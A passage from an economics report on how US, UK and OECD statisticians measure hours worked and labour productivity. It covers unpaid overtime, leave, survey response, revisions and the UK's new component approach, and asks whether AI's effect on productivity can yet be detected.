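If an employee paid for 40 hours a week works less unpaid overtime because of the time she saves, BLS captures that whole saving through the household survey. BLS misses any further saving that takes her below 40 hours. If she reports that she usually works 40 hours but worked 36 last week, BLS counts the other four as time off. If she reports that she now usually works 36, BLS assumes that her employer pays her for 36. Either way, the ratio from the household survey stays at 1, and her employer still reports 40 hours. The paid-leave ratio doesn't change either, because she earns as much leave as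 before.

The loss is a little smaller if BLS is unsure that the time off was paid. With an 80% probability of paid leave, BLS would record a fall of about 2% in the last row of the table, which is still far less than 10%.

The cap at 40 keeps the estimate from overstating time off. Without it, someone who usually works 45 hours, is paid for 40 and works 36 in a given week would count as taking nine hours off instead of four. Eldridge and colleagues report that the exact value of the cap has almost no effect on measured growth in hours or productivity, but they tested it on years when no new technology was shortening salaried employees' workweeks.

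Hours estimates easily capture other responses to the same time saving. If the firm moves its analysts to a 36-hour contract, it reports 36 hours, so the change enters the estimate at the first step. If it lays off some analysts, the number of jobs falls. If the analyst is a freelancer, BLS uses the hours she reports, with no cap at 40.

The estimates also depend on how accurately people report their hours. Harley Frazis and Jay Stewart, whom Eldridge and colleagues cite, found from time diaries that people with more education overstated their hours in the household survey and people with less education understated them. An analyst who has reported 45 hours a week for years may keep reporting 45 after her week shrinks to 41, and BLS would then record no change.

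If one employee in four went from a 40-hour week to 39 hours without a change in contract, true hours would fall by 0.6%, and BLS would miss almost all of it. The missed decline would be about six times the 0.1 percentage points that the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add to productivity growth each year. The error would be largest where salaried work is common. In 2021, salaried and other nonhourly staff made up about 62% of employees in professional and business services, compared with about 40% in nondurable manufacturing.

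Unpaid overtime can also add only a limited amount to measured productivity. If AI eliminated all unpaid overtime, measured hours would fall by about 4%, and measured productivity would have a one-time rise of a little over 4%. The effects most forecasters expect are well within that limit.

### What changed in November 2022

BLS has used this method since November 2022. Until 2006, the establishment survey collected hours only for production and nonsupervisory employees, who make up about 80% of the workforce. BLS estimated the hours of everyone else by multiplying the hours of the production group by a ratio from the household survey. It kept doing this for years after hours for all employees became available.

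The old method left out all unpaid overtime by salaried people in the production group, who were about 24% of all employees. It also relied on the household survey's ratio of nonproduction to production employees' average hours, and the error in that ratio changed from year to year. In 2007 the ratio was 1.13 in the survey and 1.03 in time diaries. In 2010 it was 1.16 in the survey and 1.24 in the diaries. Some of this change in the error is probably noise in the diaries, but a changing error distorts estimates of growth.

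The new method raised the estimated level of hours by about 3%, which lowered the level of productivity by a similar percentage. Eldridge and colleagues put the increase in hours at 3.3%, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A New Methodology for Estimating Hours Worked for U.S. Labor Productivity Measurement* puts it at 2.8%.

The new method hardly changed estimated growth over long periods. With the second quarter of 2006 set to 100, productivity at the end of 2019 stood at 120.8 under the new method and 120.7 under the old one. Over the next two years, productivity rose 5.1% under the new method and 4.6% under the old, a gap of almost 0.3 percentage points a year. Output was the same in both calculations, so the whole gap came from how BLS estimated hours. The gap is nearly three times the effect of AI in the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, though those two years were very unusual.

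The two methods also give different estimates from quarter to quarter, although both come from the same organisation and use much the same surveys. Before the pandemic, their estimates of annualised growth in hours typically differed by about half a percentage point. The difference reached 2.3 points in the second quarter of 2020 and 2.1 points, in the other direction, at the end of 2021.

The gaps between the old and new methods are larger and last longer in individual industries. Hours in the information industry, which includes software publishing, fell by 0.7% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 under the old method and by 0.4% under the new. Retail hours were flat under the old method and fell by 0.4% a year under the new. Changing the method could therefore make an AI effect of a few tenths of a point in one industry appear or disappear.

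### Unpaid overtime and leave in bad times

Unpaid overtime tends to fall when firms have less work, so recessions are a test of whether BLS can detect a change in salaried hours. Eldridge and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Stephanie Aaronson and Andrew Figura on how off-the-clock hours move with the business cycle. Aaronson and Figura used the household survey to compare hours worked with simulated hours paid, but did not account for paid leave.

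The new series does show such a movement between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, when the off-the-clock ratio fell from 1.040 to 1.031. This alone lowered measured hours by 0.9%. Hours also fall more in recessions under the new method than under the old one. In the first half of 2020, they fell at an annual rate of 27.4% under the new method and 23.4% under the old. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, the annual rates were 5.4% and 5.1%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds it hard to pinpoint the cause of these differences, but considers them consistent with better measurement of unpaid work.

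So the ratio can show a sudden fall in overtime across the economy, but not its cause. Weak demand and a helpful AI tool would both lower the ratio, and in a recession both might lower it in the same quarter.

The ratio also drifted down in ordinary times, from 1.049 in 2006 to 1.040 at the end of 2019. This lowered the growth of measured hours by a little over 0.06 percentage points a year and raised productivity growth by the same amount. Without the adjustment, BLS would have missed a trend more than half as large as the AI effect that the Congressional Budget Office assumes. The drift came before offices had generative AI, so it had other causes, and these could make it continue.

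Leave is harder to track because BLS counts the leave people earn rather than the leave they take. If employees with more spare time start using leave they used to let lapse, they work less, but the paid-leave ratio stays the same. Conversely, an employee who skips five days of her usual leave works about 2% more hours that year than BLS credits to her.

Eldridge and colleagues tried a version of the ratio that used the household survey to track the leave people took. Nearly all the variation was seasonal, so they judged the gain minimal and kept the simpler method. They name the pandemic as a notable exception and mention further research on it. The official ratio did fall in early 2020, from 0.925 to 0.917, but they think this was mostly because the people who lost their jobs worked in hotels, restaurants and other low-paid industries, where paid leave is rare. Losing these workers raised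 average leave among those still employed, even if nobody took more than before.

A year in which people take an unusual amount of leave can therefore produce a false change in productivity, followed by a false change in the opposite direction when leave returns to normal. Growth measured from 2020 to a later year would include this error.

### Missing answers and a missing month

Only about 53% of the employers in the establishment survey report how many people they employ, and 57% of those also report hours. The estimate of weekly hours for the whole economy therefore rests on about 30% of the sample. That is still a very large number of workplaces, so the main danger is bias. If firms that adopt AI early are also more or less likely to report hours, the average could change because of who responds, even if actual hours stay the same.

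BLS can check the number of jobs against the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers 97% of employment, but it can't check weekly hours this way because the census doesn't collect them.

The response rate for the household survey has also dropped, from around nine in ten households in the early 2010s to about two in three in 2025. BLS weights the answers to match the population, but people who work long hours may be harder to reach, and weighting might not fully correct for that. A falling response rate makes it more likely that any such bias is changing, which would distort measured growth.

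The federal government shutdown of autumn 2025 prevented interviewers from carrying out the household survey for October. They could not make up for it later by asking people to remember one particular week, but employers could still report October's payroll from their records. The gap therefore affects estimates for the self-employed and the off-the-clock ratio, while data on jobs and hours paid are largely intact.

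BLS normally estimates the off-the-clock ratio for each industry from three months of interviews. Eldridge and colleagues found that a single month gave unreliable results in some industries. With two months instead of three, the margin of error is roughly a fifth wider if each month has about the same number of interviews.

Small errors in this ratio matter for the quarterly figures because BLS reports growth at an annual rate. If the ratio is 0.1% too low in one quarter, productivity growth is about 0.4 percentage points too high that quarter, and about 0.4 points too low in the next if the ratio recovers. The effect on growth over several years is negligible. In its note on the shutdown, BLS mentions only that it delayed publication.

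### Revisions to hours and revisions to output

BLS publishes its first estimate for a quarter within 40 days of the quarter's end, a second estimate about 30 days later and a third about 60 days after that. BLS revises the estimates again each year, when it checks its job counts against the fuller census and the Bureau of Economic Analysis updates GDP.

The figures for 2024 to 2026 changed a good deal. All figures in the table are growth in output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, with single quarters given at an annual rate.

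| Period | Successive estimates (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8, then 3.0 in March 2026 and 3.2 in November | Hours in March, output in November |
| 2025 | 2.2 on 5 March 2026, then 2.1 on 24 March and 2.3 in November | Output |
| 2025, third quarter | 4.9, then 5.2 in March 2026 | Hours |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 2.8 on 5 March 2026, then 1.8 on 24 March and 1.6 by June | Output |
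| 2026, first quarter | 0.8, then 0.3 in June | Output |
| 2026, second quarter | 1.4, then 2.1 in November | Output |
| 2026, third quarter | 3.6 in November, then 4.9 in December | Output, apart from 0.1 points |

The hours revisions came from the annual benchmark revision, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in the March 2026 edition of *Productivity and Costs*. It lowered hours in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The output figures did not change, so productivity went up, and productivity growth in 2024 rose by 0.2 percentage points to 3.0%.

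In a benchmark revision, BLS replaces the survey's number of jobs for March with the number from the census, then spreads the difference evenly over the previous 11 months. It also recalculates the months after March from the new March number, using a forecast of the jobs that new firms create and closing firms destroy.

This forecast could delay the detection of an AI effect. If AI lets new firms start with fewer staff than they used to need, a forecast based on past experience will overestimate the number of jobs, and measured productivity growth will be too low until the next benchmark, which can be more than a year away.

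The revisions to output were larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated productivity growth of 2.8% for the last quarter of 2025, with output up 2.6% and hours down 0.2%. It cut the productivity figure to 1.8% on 24 March (Reuters, 2026). By June, BLS had lowered it to 1.6%, after halving its estimate of output growth to 1.3% and leaving hours down 0.2%.

In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics incorporated the annual GDP update and raised its estimates of productivity growth for both 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 percentage points. A month later, it raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020. Revisions to output accounted for 1.2 points of this increase and revisions to hours for 0.1.

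These data would have given quite different impressions of AI's effects depending on the month in which they were cited. Brynjolfsson quoted productivity growth of 2.7% for 2025 before BLS had published a full-year figure, and the first one it published was 2.2%.

A separate article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics covers the quarters from 2000 to 2019 and finds that the first and third estimates differed by 0.76 percentage points on average, ignoring the sign. In 7 of the 79 quarters, the estimate changed from growth to decline or the reverse. BLS now warns readers that the third estimate falls between 1.0 points below and 1.4 points above the first about 80% of the time. The revision from 2.8% to 1.6% for the end of 2025 was just outside that range.

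Year-on-year growth is revised less than quarterly growth, mainly because BLS annualizes only the quarterly figure. The standard deviation of revisions between the first and third estimates was 0.32 percentage points for year-on-year growth and 1.04 for quarterly growth. When BLS revised quarterly growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.6% to 4.9%, it revised year-on-year growth from 2.1% to 2.4%.

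Revisions continue for years. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and two other BLS economists (2024) followed the estimates for each quarter from 2000 to 2015 until they were five years old. By then, estimates of productivity growth differed from the first ones by an average of 1.6 percentage points, up or down. The average revision was 0.7 points for growth in hours and about 1.7 for growth in output.

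They also tested how well the first estimate predicted the one made five years later. It explained about 90% of the variation between quarters for hours, 62% for output and 46% for productivity. The prediction is weakest for productivity because productivity is the difference between output and hours, and their errors seldom cancel.

Revisions can't show that hours are more reliable than output, because they reveal only the errors that someone later corrects. BLS uses the census to correct its job counts, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis receives fuller data on output for years afterwards, but nothing similar exists for weekly hours. BLS never revises the leave data, and it changes the household survey's figures only when it recalculates seasonal patterns. If the analyst reported 45 hours out of habit, BLS never corrects that answer.

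Some revisions change what counts as output. In 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting research and development, and original works of art and entertainment, as investment. Glaser and colleagues calculate that that year's revision raised estimated annual productivity growth between 1995 and 2011 by 0.15 percentage points, which is more than the Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add.

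Growth in 2000–2015 averaged 2.2% a year in the first estimates and 1.9% after five years of revisions. Estimates for the latest quarters have been through fewer revisions than those for the 2010s, so if the old pattern held, recent growth would look about 0.3 percentage points too strong by comparison. Revisions have so far raised growth for 2024 from 2.8% to 3.2%, but several rounds of GDP revisions for that year are still to come.

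## United Kingdom: different productivity figures for the same quarter

UK output per hour rose by either 0.4% or 2.1% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published both figures in *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK* (May 2026). Both use the same estimate of output, which rose 1.1%, but different estimates of hours worked. Hours rose 0.7% according to a household survey but fell about 1% according to a calculation that starts from tax records.

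The British figures that month could show either no sign of AI or productivity growing three times as fast as the ONS then estimated for the 2010s, depending on the labour data used. Both calculations use the same output, so the choice of labour data alone accounts for the gap.

### Why the Labour Force Survey became unreliable

For many years the ONS's only measure of productivity used the direct method, with hours from the Labour Force Survey. Richard Heys, the ONS's deputy chief economist, explains in *How the ONS measures productivity* (2026) that people have become less willing to answer the survey, as in many other countries, and that this made the estimate of hours more uncertain. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, date the sampling problems mainly to the pandemic and the years since. In October 2023 the ONS suspended the survey's results because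 too few people were answering, and it later brought them back with new weights.

The low response rate biased the survey because people with jobs were underrepresented among those who answered. The Resolution Foundation's *Official labour market data has lost almost a million workers*, a 2024 summary of research by a think tank that studies living standards, estimated that the survey had understated employment growth since 2019 by 930,000. Undercounting workers makes output per worker look too high.

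Statisticians can try to correct for missing people by weighting the survey answers, but this also changes the results. New weights in December 2024 raised estimated employment in the second quarter of that year by 402,000. According to The Productivity Institute, the ONS cut its estimate of growth in output per worker from 0.9% to 0.3% and in output per hour from −0.3% to −0.9%, a change of 0.6 points in each without any new interviews.

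Since January 2024 the ONS has also tried to get more people to respond to the survey by using bigger samples, paying participants and returning to face-to-face interviews. Heys wrote in June 2026 that responses were close to their level before the pandemic. But this improvement also distorts the productivity figures. If the survey captures 96% of all workers one year and 97% the next, measured employment grows by about 1% even if actual employment hasn't changed, and output per worker seems to fall by about 1%.

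The ONS warned of this effect and expects it to be temporary. James Benford, who runs its surveys, pointed out that the opposite error occurred up to 2023, when the survey was losing workers and so made productivity growth look too strong. A comparison between the early 2020s and the middle of the decade therefore combines two errors of opposite sign. The repair may not account for the whole gap. In November 2026 the ONS reported that the survey's count of employees was still growing faster than the count in tax records, and that it was still investigating why.

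### Counting employees from tax records

In August 2024 the ONS began publishing a second series that uses payroll tax records. British employers deduct income tax from wages under a system called Pay As You Earn and report each payment to the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC). These reports, known as Real Time Information, cover nearly every employee, so falling survey responses don't affect them.

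They leave out the self-employed, whom the ONS adds from the Labour Force Survey. It then subtracts sole directors of their own companies, who could otherwise be counted twice. It makes no adjustment for employees outside the tax system.

The survey and tax-record counts of employees grew at much the same pace from 2014 to 2022 and then diverged. Over the six quarters to the start of 2026, the survey count rose by 377,000 while the tax-record count fell by 133,000. In the Resolution Foundation study *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, Pittaway and Hunsaker (2026) compare the survey's 1.7% employment growth in 2025 with a 0.1% fall in their own count from tax data, and call the gap implausible.

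The ONS led with the survey-based figure in May 2026. In June it advised people to use the series based on tax records, and in August it led with that series. According to Heys, the reason is that annual growth in the survey-based figure stays distorted after responses have recovered, because it compares this year's good sample with last year's poor one.

The May bulletin also mentions that the tax-based series moves more as economic theory would predict, falling after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised costs and then recovering. But people want to use the series to test theories, so its agreement with theory is a poor reason to prefer it. Its near-complete coverage of employees is a much better reason.

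### Four figures for one year

In August the ONS published growth in output per worker and output per hour for the year to the second quarter of 2026, calculating each from both sources. All the figures use the same 1.2% rise in output. *The boom in the denominator*, by Jun Du, managing director of The Productivity Institute, compares the results.

| Year to 2026 Q2 | Labour Force Survey | Tax records | Difference due to source |
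|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | +0.4% | +1.4% | 1.0 points |
| Output per hour | −0.2% | +0.7% | 0.9 points |
| Difference due to concept | 0.6 points | 0.7 points | |

Switching from the survey to the tax records raises productivity growth by about one percentage point, both per worker and per hour. The survey showed the number of workers rising 0.7%, while the tax records imply a fall of about 0.2%.

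Growth in output per hour is 0.6 or 0.7 points lower than growth in output per worker. This gap equals the growth in average hours, because output per worker is output per hour multiplied by average hours. Both columns use the same average hours, from the Labour Force Survey, so the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 is only rounding.

Du concludes that much of the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic figures comes from the choice of denominator rather than a dispute over data. The gap between +1.4% and −0.2% is 1.6 points, but only about one point of it is due to the difference in data source. Du makes the same criticism of a comparison widely reported in the press that summer, 1.6% a year against 0.2%, but there it seems mistaken. Those figures come from Barbas and colleagues, who describe both series as output per worker, so the difference between them should be due only to the source.

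The warning is right in general, but the concept gap is only as reliable as the average-hours data behind it. If average hours did not really rise by 0.6% or 0.7% that year, the gap would be an error in the data rather than a difference in concept.

### The tax records hold no hours

Employers tell the tax authority how many people they paid and how much, but not how long those people worked. For both series, the ONS calculates total hours by multiplying the number of workers by the average hours in the Labour Force Survey. Pittaway and Hunsaker build their own series in a similar way and concede that it corrects only for "who is working, not how long they work for".

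HMRC had planned to make employers report hours as well, but has dropped the plan. Du thinks this ended the chance of fixing the problem with tax data. Tax records can show job losses within weeks, but not a shorter working day.

A fault in the survey can therefore still affect the tax-based series, which was meant to avoid such faults. In May 2026 an operational error left the ONS with too few telephone interviewers, and responses suffered from 3 May to 10 June, with some after-effects for another week. When the ONS simulated the same fault in 2025 data, employment rates hardly changed, but average hours changed slightly more. If the effect was the same in 2026, growth in output per hour on the tax-based series would have been 0.6% without the fault, rather than the published 0.7%. This error is small and should reverse a year later.

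Pittaway and Hunsaker argue that changes in average hours do not drive their results. The average worker worked 31.9 hours a week in the two years to mid-2026 and 31.8 in the two years before, and the results are much the same for output per job as for output per hour. Their argument holds if the survey measures changes in average hours correctly. A few weeks after they published it, the ONS released evidence that the survey had been measuring those changes incorrectly for well over a decade.

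### What the component approach changed

The ONS's *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* appeared in September 2026, with annual estimates from 1997 to 2024. The approach became the headline measure on 17 November, and the ONS now shows the two older series only for comparison.

The new method estimates jobs, workers and average hours separately. To estimate average hours, statisticians scale employees' usual paid hours to match the Annual Survey of Hours and Earnings, an employer survey. They then adjust for overtime and absences, including furlough (the pandemic scheme in which the state paid the wages of staff sent home). The jobs figures come mostly from another employer survey, Workforce Jobs. Its results arrive too late for the newest quarter, so the ONS estimates that quarter using the growth rate from the tax records.

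The revisions go back to 1997. Several of the figures below come from Taylor (2026), *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, and the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour*.

| | Old method | Component approach |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, growth a year, 2009–2019 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Output per hour, growth a year, 2007–2019 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Output per job, growth a year, 1997–2007 | 1.9% | 1.7% |
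| Output per job, growth a year, 2009–2019 | about 1.0% | about 1.0% |
| Total hours in 2024, compared with the 1997–2007 average | +18.5% | +11.1% |
| Average weekly hours, 2007 to 2024 | +1% | −5% |

Output per job grew at about the same rate in the 2010s under both methods, so almost the entire revision to output per hour comes from average hours. The revised figures still show a productivity slowdown in Britain after the 2008 financial crisis, but a smaller one. The Resolution Foundation stresses that the revision does not change output, wages or incomes.

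Cliodhna Taylor, head of productivity statistics at the ONS, attributes the old error to a growing overestimate of average hours in the direct method. The ONS says the difference comes mainly from scaling usual hours to employers' reports and counting annual leave explicitly. Leave entitlements have increased since 1997. If people keep forgetting to report leave as entitlements rise, the overestimate grows every year, which would explain at least part of the drift.

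Some economists anticipated the revision. Sophie Piton and Fabrizio Cadamagnani, writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, cited an estimate by Josh Martin and Taylor that a component approach would add 0.4 points a year to productivity growth between 2010 and 2019. Du notes that this was independent research, not an ONS assessment, and that it changed the estimates of jobs as well as average hours. The official revision for 2009 to 2019 was larger, at 0.6 points a year.

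An error of 0.6 points a year in the UK's headline productivity statistic adds up over ten years to about 6% of output per hour. The error is six times the size of the AI effect that the Congressional Budget Office expects in the United States. Statisticians found it by comparing the survey with other sources, and a longer run of the old series would not have exposed it. In May 2026 the ONS drew a 95% confidence band around the 2009 to 2019 trend and found the latest survey-based figure inside it, because the band allowed for scatter around the trend but not for an error in the trend.

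The revision also changes the baseline for detecting the effects of AI. Growth of 1.1% a year would be faster than the old average of 0.7% but slower than the new average of 1.3%. Comparing recent growth with past growth is meaningful only if both are measured with the same method.

The new method also has weaknesses, and the ONS still labels the estimates "official statistics in development". A change to the Workforce Jobs collection system in late 2025 brought in many new firms at once, which temporarily enlarged a bias between new and continuing firms. The survey of hours and earnings covers one pay period each April, so it cannot detect a change in paid hours that starts in May until the following year.

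As in the American payroll survey, employers would probably report the same hours for a salaried employee who finishes early on an unchanged contract. The component approach would then capture her shorter day only through the later adjustments for hours that differ from usual. The old direct method would have captured it if she reported her hours accurately. The component approach is very likely better at tracking the slow decline in working time, but it may be no better, or even worse, at detecting informal reductions like this.

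### The last two years on three measures

The table gives growth in output per hour over the previous four quarters. The first two columns are the August estimates, and the third is from November, by which time the ONS had also revised its estimates of output.

| Year to | Labour Force Survey | Tax records | Component approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 2025 Q4 | −0.7% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
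| 2026 Q1 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 2026 Q2 | −0.2% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Average | 0.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

In November 2025, the ONS estimated that output per hour in the third quarter of 2025 was 3.1% above its 2019 average. A year later, its headline figure for the same quarter was 6.2% above that average.

On the component approach, output per hour rose 2.5% and output per worker rose 2.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 average; it would be 3.4% above if the ONS had kept the survey-based measure. Output per worker is 5.6% above 2019 on the component approach and 5.5% above on the tax records. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods differ a good deal, but it is weaker evidence for the newest quarter, where the component approach takes its growth in employee jobs from the tax records.

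The new figures also almost eliminate the gap between growth in output per hour and growth in output per worker in the year to the second quarter of 2026. In the August figures, output per hour had grown 0.7 points more slowly than output per worker on the tax-based series. In November, the component approach put growth at 1.7% for output per hour and 1.6% for output per worker, which means average hours fell slightly instead of rising as the August figures implied. Revisions to output cannot explain this change because they affect both measures equally. The part of the gap that Du attributed to the choice of denominator came mostly from a problem with the survey's hours data.

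Average hours remain the most erratic part of the calculation. The ONS's table implies that output per hour rose by about 2.5% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, while output per worker stayed flat. For both to be true, the average British worker would have had to cut weekly hours by about 2.5%, or most of an hour, within three months. Few people would believe that hours really fell this much, but the apparent fall explains the 4.1% at the top of the table, which dropped to 1.6% one quarter later.

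The jump matters a great deal to accounts of a recent revival because many of them start around then. On the component approach, output per hour grew 3.3% a year from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, but only 2.3% a year if the period starts one quarter later. Growth in output per worker varies much less with the starting quarter, at 1.8% a year from the earlier start and 2.1% from the later one.

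Over a year or two, output per worker is probably a safer guide to British productivity than output per hour, even though output per hour is the better measure in principle. Over a decade, output per hour is the safer guide, because noise in average hours matters less and output per worker grows more slowly when people move to shorter weeks.

### Is the revival real?

Most of the public argument took place in July and August 2026, before the component estimates were published, and was about why the tax-based figures had improved.

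Barbas and colleagues mainly examined whether productivity had risen. Output per worker rose 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 using tax records, but 0.3% using the survey. They considered whether differences in definition and coverage could explain the gap, and attributed it to the survey's sampling problems. As a check, they looked at wages, which tend to follow productivity in the long run, and found that several measures of real earnings had risen along with the tax-based series.

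Pittaway and Hunsaker asked what could have caused it. On their estimates, output per hour fell 0.7% a year in the two years to mid-2024 and rose 1.1% a year in the next two. The main reason was hours:

| Growth a year | GDP | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Q1 to 2019 Q4 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 2022 Q3 to 2024 Q2 | 0.9% | 1.6% | −0.7% |
| 2024 Q3 to 2026 Q2 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

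They calculate that slower growth in hours accounts for 77% of the improvement in productivity growth between the last two periods, and faster GDP growth accounts for the rest. Hours still rose slightly in the latest period, so the 1.1% productivity growth itself came from rising output.

They then tested several explanations that would make the improvement less impressive. One is that a cooling labour market can raise productivity for a while, because firms cut the least useful hours first. But this pattern is much weaker in Britain than in the United States. Based on the correlation over the period from 1972 to 2019, they would expect the slowdown in hours to add only 0.3 points, about a sixth of the change.

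Workers had not moved out of low-productivity industries either, and shifts between 19 broad sectors contributed almost nothing to productivity growth. Many people expected hospitality to shrink after the government raised the minimum wage and employers' payroll taxes in April 2025, but its share of employee jobs was 6.6%, the same as in the late 2010s. Jobs in occupations with below-median pay grew 3.4% in the year to April 2025, compared with 1.4% in better-paid occupations. Investment stayed at 19% of GDP, so workers had not received much more equipment. With these explanations ruled out, Pittaway and Hunsaker are left with total factor productivity, which they admit is a name for what economists cannot explain.

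Du accepts that the measured improvement is real but doubts that firms have become better at what they do. Weak firms may be closing instead. Suppose a town has two cafés with ten staff each, one producing £30 an hour per worker and the other £50, for an average of £40. If the weaker café closes and the better one takes on its staff and still produces £50 an hour per worker, average output per hour rises by 25%, although neither café has improved. Hospitality's share of jobs and the number of waiters stay the same, so the gain would appear in Pittaway and Hunsaker's tests as growth within the sector.

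The statistics on firms fit this account. In 2024, 14% of firms closed and 12.6% were new, the second year in a row with more closures than openings. An analysis of data on individual firms would show how much of the improvement came this way, but Du knows of none for the recent period. Du also considers the wage check inconclusive, because median pay rises when low-paid jobs disappear.

That last objection is hard to reconcile with the occupational figures, which show low-paid jobs growing faster. But those figures end in April 2025, when employers had only just begun to pay the higher taxes and wages. The ONS published the next year's survey in October 2026, so economists can now repeat the test on a period when the higher costs applied.

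Du's description of the revival as a boom in the denominator is less persuasive, because producing the same output in fewer hours is a gain in productivity and is what a labour-saving technology would cause. The important question is why hours stopped growing, which the table does not show. The latest figures also weaken Du's description. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.0%, as fast as in the late 2010s, and hours fell 0.5%, so four-fifths of the growth in output per hour came from output. That is only one quarter's figure, and the ONS may well revise it.

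The recovery also started from a low point. Pittaway and Hunsaker estimate that output per hour fell 0.7% a year for two years and then grew 1.1% a year for two years, which left it less than 1% higher than at the start. Some sectors have only stopped shrinking. Finance, for example, had been lowering national productivity growth by 0.7 points a year and then had no effect on it, but its output remained almost 10% below its late-2010s average.

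### AI's part in it

None of these economists credits AI with the revival. Barbas and colleagues examine the size of the pickup and the reliability of the sources, but their data cannot identify its cause. Du's explanation does not depend on new technology. Pittaway and Hunsaker consider AI directly and conclude that it is too early to credit AI with the pickup.

They point to how few firms use AI heavily. Among British firms with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from 23% in autumn 2023 to 46% in June 2026, but only 4.6% used it extensively. In a separate survey of businesses, 17% said AI had raised their revenue per employee over the past three years, while 62% expected it to do so over the next three.

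Productivity growth rose by 1.9 percentage points a year and stayed at the higher rate for two years, which made output per hour about 3.8% higher than it would otherwise have been. If firms' share of hours roughly matched their share of the number of firms, the 4.6% of firms that use AI extensively would have had to raise their output per hour by more than 80% to produce the whole increase. The 17% that report a benefit would have needed an average gain of about 22%. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the gains required are smaller than this, but AI could hardly have produced the whole increase alone. It could have contributed a few tenths of a point, which would be consistent with all these figures.

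Information and communication, the sector that includes software firms, made the largest contribution to productivity growth over the two years, at 0.5 points a year. It had already contributed 0.4 points a year between 2016 and 2019, before generative AI was on sale, so AI or other factors could explain the extra 0.1 points. Computer programming drove the sector's rapid growth in the second quarter of 2026, which could also reflect the use of AI. The figures for output by sector since the start of 2024 are provisional, because the ONS first estimates them from firms' turnover.

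Time saved by AI could also show up as shorter working hours. On the component approach, average hours per job fell 3.9% between 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. The shortfall from the 1997 average widened by 3.5 points, of which lower usual hours account for 1.5, changes in the mix of employment for 1.0, and a residual group of reasons for 0.8. That group includes unpaid overtime, so if AI were reducing the extra hours salaried staff work, some of the saving should appear there. But it also includes parental leave and other absences, and the comparison starts three years before most office workers had heard of generative AI. Average hours have been falling since the late 1990s, well before AI could have contributed.

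Industry figures would help separate these possibilities, because a real AI effect should be stronger in industries that use AI more. The ONS plans to publish industry figures on the new basis in March 2027. Until then, its estimates of output per hour by industry still use hours from the Labour Force Survey.

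## Comparing hours and productivity across countries

Statisticians in some other countries, like those in Britain, rely on what people remember about the previous week's work. Comparisons of AI's effect on productivity in the United States and Europe may therefore reflect differences in questionnaires as much as differences in the economies.

In 2018, before offices had generative AI, Ward and colleagues studied why similar rich countries seemed to be surprisingly far apart in productivity. They suspected that the gaps came partly from how each country counts labour. The OECD and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had just surveyed national statisticians and found that many countries made no adjustments to match their labour figures to GDP, especially for hours.

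### The OECD's recount of hours

To see how much this mattered, they estimated hours again with a simplified component method, which Ahmad describes in *Statistical insights*, a summary on the OECD's blog. They started from the hours people said they usually worked in their main job in the EU and American household surveys. They adjusted these for overtime, flexible hours and second jobs, again using people's own answers, and then subtracted the weeks people spent on holiday, sick, on maternity leave or absent for other reasons.

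The direct method always gave more hours than the recount. Countries that used it with little or no adjustment had therefore looked less productive than they were, and in many of them the productivity gap shrank by about 10 percentage points. The British figures changed like this:

| Gap between British output per hour and that of | Official hours | Recounted hours |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 16% |
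| Germany | 22% | 14% |
| France | 20% | 11% |

A single revision to estimates of British hours raised British output per hour from 76% to 84% of the American level. That is a rise of about a tenth, so the revision must have cut measured British hours by a little under a tenth. If AI added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes for the United States, it would take about a century to raise output per hour by as much.

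The recount also changed the rankings. Britain overtook Italy, and Austria moved ahead of France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Germany. Either the old Austrian figure was badly wrong or the recount overcorrected it, and the recount alone isn't enough to tell which.

The recount may overcorrect because of how it treats holidays. Ward and colleagues had no comparable data on the leave people took, so they assumed that everyone takes all the leave the law entitles them to. If an employee is entitled to 25 days and takes 20, the method undercounts her work by five days, or about 2% of her working year. If that were typical of a country, it would account for a fifth of a 10% correction. The method can also overcount hours, because many employers offer more leave than the legal minimum. Ahmad points out that the share of leave people take probably varies with a country's working culture, so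 the error will not be the same everywhere.

Since January 2019, the OECD has applied the correction to Austria, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It called this a stopgap until those countries improved their own estimates. Many EU countries were already working on improvements, and their exemptions from the European accounting rules were due to expire by 2020. The OECD was still replacing the hours figures for all ten countries in its 2025 comparison of productivity levels.

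### Do the errors cancel in growth rates?

Most discussions of AI are about growth, where the study seems more reassuring. Ahmad reports that the recount showed no systematic bias in growth rates. The OECD still describes the effect on growth as marginal, since a constant percentage error cancels out in growth rates. In the notes to its annual hours series, the OECD likewise offers the data for comparing trends but calls them "unsuitable" for comparing levels in a given year.

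But the error has to be very steady. An overcount of hours that shrank from 10% to 9% over five years would add almost 0.2 percentage points a year to measured productivity growth, nearly twice the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of AI's effect.

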